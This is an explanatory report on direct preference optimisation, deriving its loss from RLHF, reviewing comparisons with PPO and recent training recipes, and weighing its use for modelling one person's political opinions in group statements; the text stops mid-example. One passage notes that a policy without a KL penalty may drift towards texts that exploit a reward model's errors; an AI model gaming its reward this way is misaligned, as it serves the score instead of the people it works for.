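# Direct preference optimisation as a way to model one person's stated opinions

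## Policies, preferences and the idea of a model for each person

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts in which someone has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler way to get a result that had until then required training a second model to score texts and then using reinforcement learning. DPO is usually used to make a model's answers better liked by people in general. Some researchers would instead use it to train a model on what one person has written about a political question, so that the model's probabilities show how well any other text on that question fits the person's view.

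*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each member of a group by a model of that member's opinion, and uses the models together to write a statement that the group could accept. Blair and Larson write that these models would "ideally" come from DPO, but their experiments use ordinary language models with a person's opinion pasted into the prompt. In this report, a personal policy is any model meant to reflect one person's view, however it was made, and a prompted policy is a personal policy made by prompting alone. Evidence about prompted policies may or may not carry over to policies trained with DPO.

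### Tokens, probabilities and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained has a list of 50,257. At each point in a text the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

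$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer, so people usually work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Each extra token adds zero or a negative number, so a long text tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of what either argues. This is a problem when log-probabilities are used to measure agreement.

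The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing the next action and is unrelated to government policy. A language model is such a rule if each action is writing the next token. Ziegler and colleagues treat it as one, fixing the prompt and letting the model generate the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy for whole texts, as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. The two definitions agree because the token probabilities determine the text probabilities.

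The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. Developers freeze a copy of it and keep the trained policy close to that copy.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT, and it is easier to understand after RLHF. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. But it remains the standard way to teach a model things that people can recognise more easily than they can specify.

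*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three stages, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each token in the example answers. The resulting model served as the reference policy for the later training.

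**Reward modelling.** Next the contractors compared answers that models had written to the same prompt. Comparisons avoid a problem that Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments, where people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ouyang and colleagues gave each contractor between four and nine answers to rank. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. This model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$.

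Something has to connect that number to the choices people make. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one text to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, researchers minimise the average of

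$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the text the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they passed over. If the model already has the preferred text ahead by 3, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.05 and training hardly moves. If the model has it behind by 3, the loss is about 3.05.

Under this assumption, rewards have no natural zero, because adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A fitted reward can therefore show that someone prefers one text to another, but not that they find either acceptable. The Bradley-Terry model also rules out circular preferences. If a person usually picks text A over B, and B over C, the model predicts that they will pick A over C even more often. People's choices mostly fit this pattern, but not always.

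**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with higher scores. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the texts the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own texts. β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a text that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy loses about 0.23 from its reward.

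The reward model was trained on comparisons among texts of a certain kind, and its scores are reliable only for similar texts. Without the penalty, a policy trained to score well may drift towards texts for which the scores are wrong, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as exploiting the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment would end up writing incoherent text, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent as well as to keep it within the range the reward model could score reliably. The penalty also preserves some variety, since the policy would otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

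The reward in this set-up is given for a whole text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for instance, the policy produces a summary one token at a time, but the reward model scores the entire summary. The score contains no information about which words were responsible for it.

Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. DPO keeps RLHF's Bradley-Terry assumption and penalised goal, but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

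### Why anyone wants a policy for each person

Reward modelling of this sort pools everyone's comparisons, but Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. They accept that no system can match everyone's preferences, and suggest models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups or fine-tune to them.

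For ordinary chatbot answers, pooling loses rather little. When the same researchers trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest, accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the contractors in the training set. People want broadly similar things from a recipe or a summary. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, point out that this is not a safe assumption on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways, where well-informed people can reasonably disagree. Suppose half of a group prefers a very heavy wealth tax to none, and the other half prefers none. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives the two options equal reward, as it would for a person who was indifferent, even though everyone in the group has a preference.

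Systems that draft group statements from free-text opinions create a practical need to predict each person's preferences. Bakker and colleagues asked people in small groups in the UK to each write a paragraph on a policy question, then had a language model draft 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement. They needed to know which draft the members would like best, but asking them is slow because they would have to read and rank many nearly identical paragraphs, and do it again after every revision. So the researchers trained a reward model that takes the question, one person's written opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. The model can score any draft for any member without asking them.

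This scoring step seems to matter a great deal. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a later system of the same type. It reports that the part which predicts each member's ranking and then counts the rankings as votes did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. It also reports that a small, dated reward model trained on people's actual rankings predicted better than a large general-purpose model used off the shelf. This favours training over prompting, at least in that setting.

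Both systems use one scoring model for everybody, with the person's opinion as an input. A personal policy scores every possible next token as well as the finished text. Blair and Larson want these token scores because their method takes each member into account while the statement is being written.

People have started to let software take part in debates for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins debates in the user's absence, writing an opinion and ranking the candidate statements. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The agents use their notes rather than DPO, but they face the same problem of getting from a person's words to a judgement on a text the person has not read.

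### A wealth tax, and an argument in four steps

An invented case will help to keep the discussion concrete. Someone writes that they support a wealth tax, but not one so heavy that the rich leave. A group is considering three statements:

- **A:** the country should introduce a moderate wealth tax.
- **B:** the country should introduce the heaviest wealth tax possible.
- **C:** the country should have no wealth tax.

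A good personal policy for this writer should favour A. The case for building such a policy and using it in a group decision is as follows.

1. A written opinion settles how its author would rank other texts on the issue.
2. DPO turns such rankings into a policy that reflects them.
3. The policy predicts the author's judgement of texts not yet seen.
4. A policy that predicts someone's judgements may stand in for them in a group decision.

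The argument needs all four, and the example already casts doubt on the opening claim. The writer clearly ranks A first, but the sentence doesn't show whether they prefer B to C. Someone who cares most about taxing wealth might prefer the heavy tax to nothing, while someone who thinks the rich would leave and take the revenue with them might prefer nothing. A preference pair made from B and C must still rank one above the other.

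A broader reason for doubt is that what people say they value can differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity in AI answers, and had then rated 29,347 answers. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on text-based measures of the same quality. Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. An opinion about a wealth tax looks more like a specific request than a general priority, which is mildly encouraging. However, these people were rating chatbot answers, and liking an answer is different from agreeing with a political statement.

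The mathematical part of the claim about DPO covers the case where preference pairs are plentiful and the Bradley-Terry model holds. One sentence about a wealth tax yields only two clear pairs, A over B and A over C, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for tens of thousands of prompts. More pairs would have to come from asking the writer or from a machine's guesses.

Prediction is the part that experiments can test most directly. In a study by Chen and colleagues, participants had a median of six conversations each. Personal information improved the accuracy of predicting their held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. The participants differed from one another in stable ways, but their histories were too short to estimate those differences well. Whether a person's written opinion on the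 issue in question would improve predictions more is a separate empirical question.

No accuracy figure alone could establish the last step. Tessler and colleagues compare predicting a ranking to casting a vote, and argue that a fair system must predict equally well for everyone. Misreading people who write in non-standard English, for example, would be like giving them a confusing ballot. On the *Habermolt* platform, opinions that agents wrote unprompted from their notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the opinions reflected the underlying model's leanings instead of the user's. Blair and Larson would not yet let personal policies decide anything, and recommend treating the statements their method produces as material for the group to discuss until the method is better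 understood.

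## How DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF's penalised objective has an exact solution that gives one best policy for each reward function, so the reward can be worked out from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy.

### Deriving the loss

Take a single prompt $x$. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own texts, so it can sit inside the same average as the reward:

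$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the fraction:

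$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

The denominator is almost a policy. It takes the reference probability of each text and scales it up or down according to the reward, but the scaled numbers do not add up to 1. Call their sum $Z(x)$, the normaliser:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

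Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ depends on the reference policy and the reward but not on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, a result that was known before DPO.

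To apply the formula to the wealth-tax example, suppose the three statements are the only possible texts, β is 1, and the writer would rather have a heavy tax than none, with rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose also that the reference policy leans towards no wealth tax.

| Statement | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
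| A: moderate tax | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| B: heaviest tax | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C: no tax | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is $Z$, and dividing by it gives the last column. A policy that stayed at the reference would score 0.70 on the penalised goal, with no penalty. A policy that always wrote A would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39. The best policy scores 1.03. With β at 0.5, the penalty is weaker and A's share rises to 0.80. With β at 2, A's share is 0.35 and the three statements are almost equally likely.

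For real texts nobody can compute $Z(x)$. GPT-2's token list allows about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normaliser is still there, but it is now a constant added to the reward of every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so in a comparison of two texts the constant cancels:

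$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

Four probabilities remain on the right, each of which a language model can compute in one pass over the text. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example it is 0.97 for A, −0.03 for B and −1.03 for C. Each value is 1.03 below the reward in the table, so the gaps between statements are unchanged.

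The last step is to fit the policy to data in the way that one would fit a reward model. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ (θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers). Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

Training then minimises the average of the negative log-probability of the choices people made:

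$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of $r$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where two functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every text a probability above zero and that $\pi$ can be any distribution. A real network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution, and several later disputes about DPO depend on this limitation.

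The same substitution works for rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. If someone ranks A first, B second and C third, the model treats this as a choice of A from all three, then a choice of B from the remaining two. The normaliser cancels at each stage. Most users of DPO still train on pairs.

### One pair, and what an update does

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and the reference policy assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred text and −38 to the rejected text. Before training, the policy is therefore more likely to write the rejected text. After some training, the log-probabilities are −36 for the preferred text and −44 for the rejected text.

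Relative to the reference, the preferred text has gained 4 in log-probability and the other has lost 6. Multiplying by β, here 0.1, gives implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.6, a margin of 1.0. The modelled chance that the person prefers the preferred text is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73. At the start, the policy and the reference were the same, so the margin was zero and the chance was 0.50. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

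A low β lets the policy move much further from the reference before the loss on a pair becomes small. A margin of 1.0 takes a relative shift of 10 in the log-probabilities when β is 0.1, but a shift of only 1 when β is 1.

Training changes θ in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. The gradient of the loss is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

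where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The bracket on the right pushes the log-probability of the preferred text up and that of the other text down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that the current policy assigns to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The pair above has a weight of 0.27 once its margin reaches 1.0, and with a margin of 3 it would have 0.05. A pair that the implicit rewards put in the wrong order by 3 has a weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

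Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, training a model to raise the probability of preferred texts and lower that of the others could make it produce meaningless output. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between the two texts' probabilities, so it can fall while both texts become less probable. A later section examines this and other errors.

DPO training needs a file of preference pairs, a starting model and a value for β. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training. The reference policy doesn't change, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review of these methods, lists lower memory use first among DPO's advantages.

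The derivation assumes that the reference policy wrote both texts in each pair and that a person then chose between them. Developers who reuse existing pairs often have no access to the model that wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that they first fine-tune a model on the preferred texts and use it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the data. Someone building a policy from a written opinion would face the same problem, since statements from political opponents may look nothing like what the reference policy would write.

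### The experiments of 2023

The original paper tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It mainly compared DPO with RLHF using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most RLHF systems used at the time.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier stood in for the person. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to make six preference pairs from each set. Because these scores were the true reward, the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained at a given distance from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained the most at every distance. It even outperformed a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores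 instead of a learned reward model's, which suggests that PPO was optimising poorly.

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and existing human comparisons of summaries. The researchers started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's did not. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 on 67% of these comparisons under the prompt used for the main results, and with each other on 65%, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the original ones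 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the ones people had preferred in the data. It roughly matched a method that takes much more computation, which generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a stand-in for RLHF because they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B without any preference training, so the experiment was not a proper comparison between DPO and RLHF.

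These results, which took almost no tuning of DPO's settings, were enough to make it popular. They are less convincing as evidence that DPO is the better method, because the models were small even for 2023 and the comparisons depended on how well the researchers had set up PPO, which is notoriously hard to do.

### Later comparisons with RLHF

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) put much more work into PPO and found that it improved greatly with large batches of training examples, normalised reward signals and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. On the Anthropic dialogue data, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 then preferred PPO's reply in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties.

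DPO did much worse than PPO on code. On a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless. Repeating DPO on new samples from the model, with test cases to show which programs worked, raised the figure to only 3.2%.

The dialogue result is probably a better guide than the code result to what personal policies would lose by using DPO, because one wrong token can make a program fail its tests but is less likely to ruin a statement about a wealth tax. The same paper's safety experiments vary how closely the reference policy matches the data. DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. The figure rose to 71.8% when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned that model on safe answers from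 the preference data. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9%, level with PPO, although the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to texts that no pair covers. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a given set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but the DPO loss has other minimisers too. Suppose the data on the wealth-tax statements contain only one pair, A over C, and β is 1. The best policy in the table above has a loss of 0.13 on that pair. A policy that writes A 5% of the time, C 1% and B 94% has a lower loss, 0.08, even though nothing in the data supports B, because the loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to C's. RLHF would penalise the rise in B from 30% to 94%, because it computes its penalty on texts that the policy writes, whereas DPO uses only the texts in the pairs.

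The formal proof relies on a reference policy that gives one text a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't do. But the effect also appeared in a small simulation whose reference policy had no zero probabilities, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy under RLHF gives the texts people prefer a higher probability than the alternatives. They report that this condition often fails in practice. When it fails, DPO improves the policy relative to the reference but may not make it favour the preferred text. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred text and −30 for the other, and training moves them to −36 and −34. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, yet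 the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the text the person rejected. A text's raw probability under a personal policy can therefore be a poor sign of the person's agreement, even when training has gone well.

#### Why training on fresh text helps

RLHF often does better than DPO, which is puzzling if the algebra makes the two methods equivalent. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments on summarising Reddit posts to investigate why. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first leads to the same policy as DPO. A reward model can contain no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the pairs it was trained on, and using it to score newly generated texts adds no human judgement.

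To test this, Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which they call offline, with online DPO, where the policy writes new texts during training and a reward model ranks them to make new preference pairs. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest and lowest scoring formed a pair. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons that offline DPO used, and the training was otherwise the same. Online DPO still did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and it could improve a policy already trained with offline DPO.

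They then tested possible explanations one at a time. More training steps did not account for the difference, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The explanation they could not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn the simple rule behind people's choices, and online training then searches among the policies that suit simple rules. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated writing behaviour directly from the pairs. One result supports this explanation: a reward model far smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

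In a result more relevant to personal policies, Swamy and colleagues measured how well different models predict which of two held-out summaries people preferred. An ordinary reward model, which scores the whole text at once, did best. A model whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, did worse still. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that, on texts the models generated themselves, separate preference models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward.

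If the aim is only to predict which finished statement a person would prefer, a reward model looks like the better tool because it is more accurate than DPO. The reason to use DPO would be that it gives scores for single tokens, which Blair and Larson's method requires and an ordinary reward model does not supply.

#### When each method wins

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic account of the differences in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so a method can fail only if a model is too limited to represent what it should learn. The reward model may be too limited to represent people's true reward. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. The policy may also be too limited to represent the ideal policy, perhaps because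 the developer can train only part of the network. Shi and colleagues judge each method by the score its policy would get on the penalised goal under the true reward.

| | Reward model strong enough | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy strong enough** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, sometimes better |
| **Policy too weak** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better | Either may win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

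RLHF does better in the lower left because it learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy within reach. DPO fits a policy directly to the preferences, but that policy cannot match them all, and the resulting compromise may score badly. Online DPO doesn't fix this, even when the texts to compare are chosen carefully. In the upper right, RLHF optimises for a wrong reward, while DPO doesn't need the weak reward model. When both models are too weak in the same way, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO.

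The researchers tested these predictions with GPT-2-large on a dataset about safe answers, comparing RLHF with online DPO. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF performed better with the weak policy, and online DPO performed better with the weak reward model.

They also use the scheme to explain earlier results. PPO may have lost the 2023 sentiment comparison because its reward model was small and had trained for only three passes over the data. This fits the runs with a learned reward, but it doesn't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the classifier's true scores. Poor optimisation seems a likelier cause there. Xu and colleagues' programming tests had a nearly perfect reward signal, so under the scheme RLHF should win them.

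The other half of the analysis assumes limited data, which is the situation with personal policies. Suppose a text has $d$ features that might affect someone's preference, but only $k$ of them do. For a simplified task with texts of two tokens, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn the preference from $n$ pairs with an error that shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks only like $d/n$. With 1,000 possible features and 10 that matter, DPO's error is roughly fourteen times larger, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because the policy must predict, at each token, how good the finished text is likely to be. That prediction depends on everything the reference policy might write next, so it is complicated even when the preference depends on only a few features.

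Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained both kinds of model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and the reward model's lead grew as the number of pairs fell. This weakens the second step of the argument for personal policies, in which DPO turns rankings into a policy that reflects them. A person's view on a wealth tax may well depend on a few considerations, such as fairness and whether the rich would leave, and DPO uses data least efficiently for this kind of preference. Even the smallest dataset was far larger than what one person is likely to provide. However, the proof covers a very artificial task and the experiments used an old, small model, so it is hard to guess how large DPO's disadvantage would be in a modern system.

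*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows that the ranking of methods also depends on the starting model. Its experiments used either DPO or a direct reward to train Qwen and Gemma models on the Anthropic dialogue data, then compared each result with the developer's own chat version of the model. The percentages exclude ties.

| Starting point | Method | Qwen win rate | Gemma win rate |
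|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Developer's chat version | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Developer's chat version | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |

DPO had the higher figure for one of the four starting models and the lower for the other three. When it started from the chat versions, it produced no detectable improvement. No test compared the methods directly, so small gaps between them mean little, but DPO's drop from 82% to 47% on Qwen is large. Anyone building a personal policy would probably start from a model that has already had preference training, as the chat versions had.

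### DPO in training recipes of 2025 and 2026

Many developers who publish how they train their models still use DPO, usually as one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern training recipe. Reinforcement learning here often means training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and DPO does not replace that training.

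The Allen Institute for AI has combined DPO with reinforcement learning in two generations of its open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps that order and reports gains at each stage for the version that reasons at length before answering.

That version of Olmo 3 learned from 200,000 preference pairs, none of which a person had judged. For each prompt, a model with 32 billion parameters generated the preferred answer, and a much weaker model, with 0.6 billion, generated the other. Ettinger and colleagues chose this method on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. A model can improve by learning to prefer the better answer even when learning to imitate that answer would make it worse. The chat version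 also used pairs judged by an AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs from the strong and weak models, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

In recipes like these, the "preference" in a preference pair is a convention for marking the direction in which to train the model. DPO evidently works on pairs that nobody chose between, which is encouraging for the idea of making pairs from a written opinion. But the Olmo team could check its results against benchmarks with known answers, while a policy trained on a machine's guesses about one person's politics can only be checked by going back to that person.

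Several developers have moved to online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the chance that each is the better one. The loss uses these chances instead of a firm winner and loser, so a near-tie hardly changes the policy. Such a label would suit the wealth-tax writer, whose sentence leaves the order of B and C open. Mistral applies online DPO to its reasoning models after reinforcement learning, to make them better at conversation. This improved the results of the models with 14 and 8 billion parameters on public chat benchmarks, but made no significant difference for the one with 3 billion.

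*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar online stage with graded preferences, which reduced the share of answers that never end to 3.8%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model that goes through reinforcement learning, then offline DPO, then online DPO, and finally a different method that trains it to follow a written charter. DPO also remains a way to adapt an existing model to one subject with little compute. *Keepace.ai* (2026), a company's report on a sports and health model, combines the DPO loss with a term that keeps the preferred answers probable.

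Other recipes have gone back to reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model for open-ended questions. Its stated reason for rejecting DPO is that the training signal should act on the policy's own outputs rather than on a fixed set of texts. Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the developers of the most capable models almost always used a reward model and online training. The recipes above come mostly from open projects and smaller models, so they don't establish what the leading companies do now.

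Online training is hard to use for a policy that models one person, because every new pair of texts needs a judgement and no one will answer thousands of questions about a wealth tax. The alternative is to train a reward model on the few answers the person has given and use it to judge the rest, but that brings back the separate reward model and any mistakes it makes about the person. Blair and Larson refer simply to DPO in their proposal, but only the offline form could run on a small, fixed set of pairs from a written opinion.

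## What a trained policy says about a text

A policy can score texts it did not write, and a group that already has several drafts may find this more useful than the policy's ability to write. Two obvious scores are the raw likelihood, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and the implicit reward, which compares the policy's likelihood with the reference policy's. These scores can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders.

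The implicit reward of a text splits into one term for each token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token's term is positive if the trained policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does.

As an example of the split, suppose the three wealth-tax statements all begin "The country should have" and end "wealth tax", with "a moderate", "a heavy" or "no" in between. The rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, the reference probabilities are the same as before, and β is still 1.

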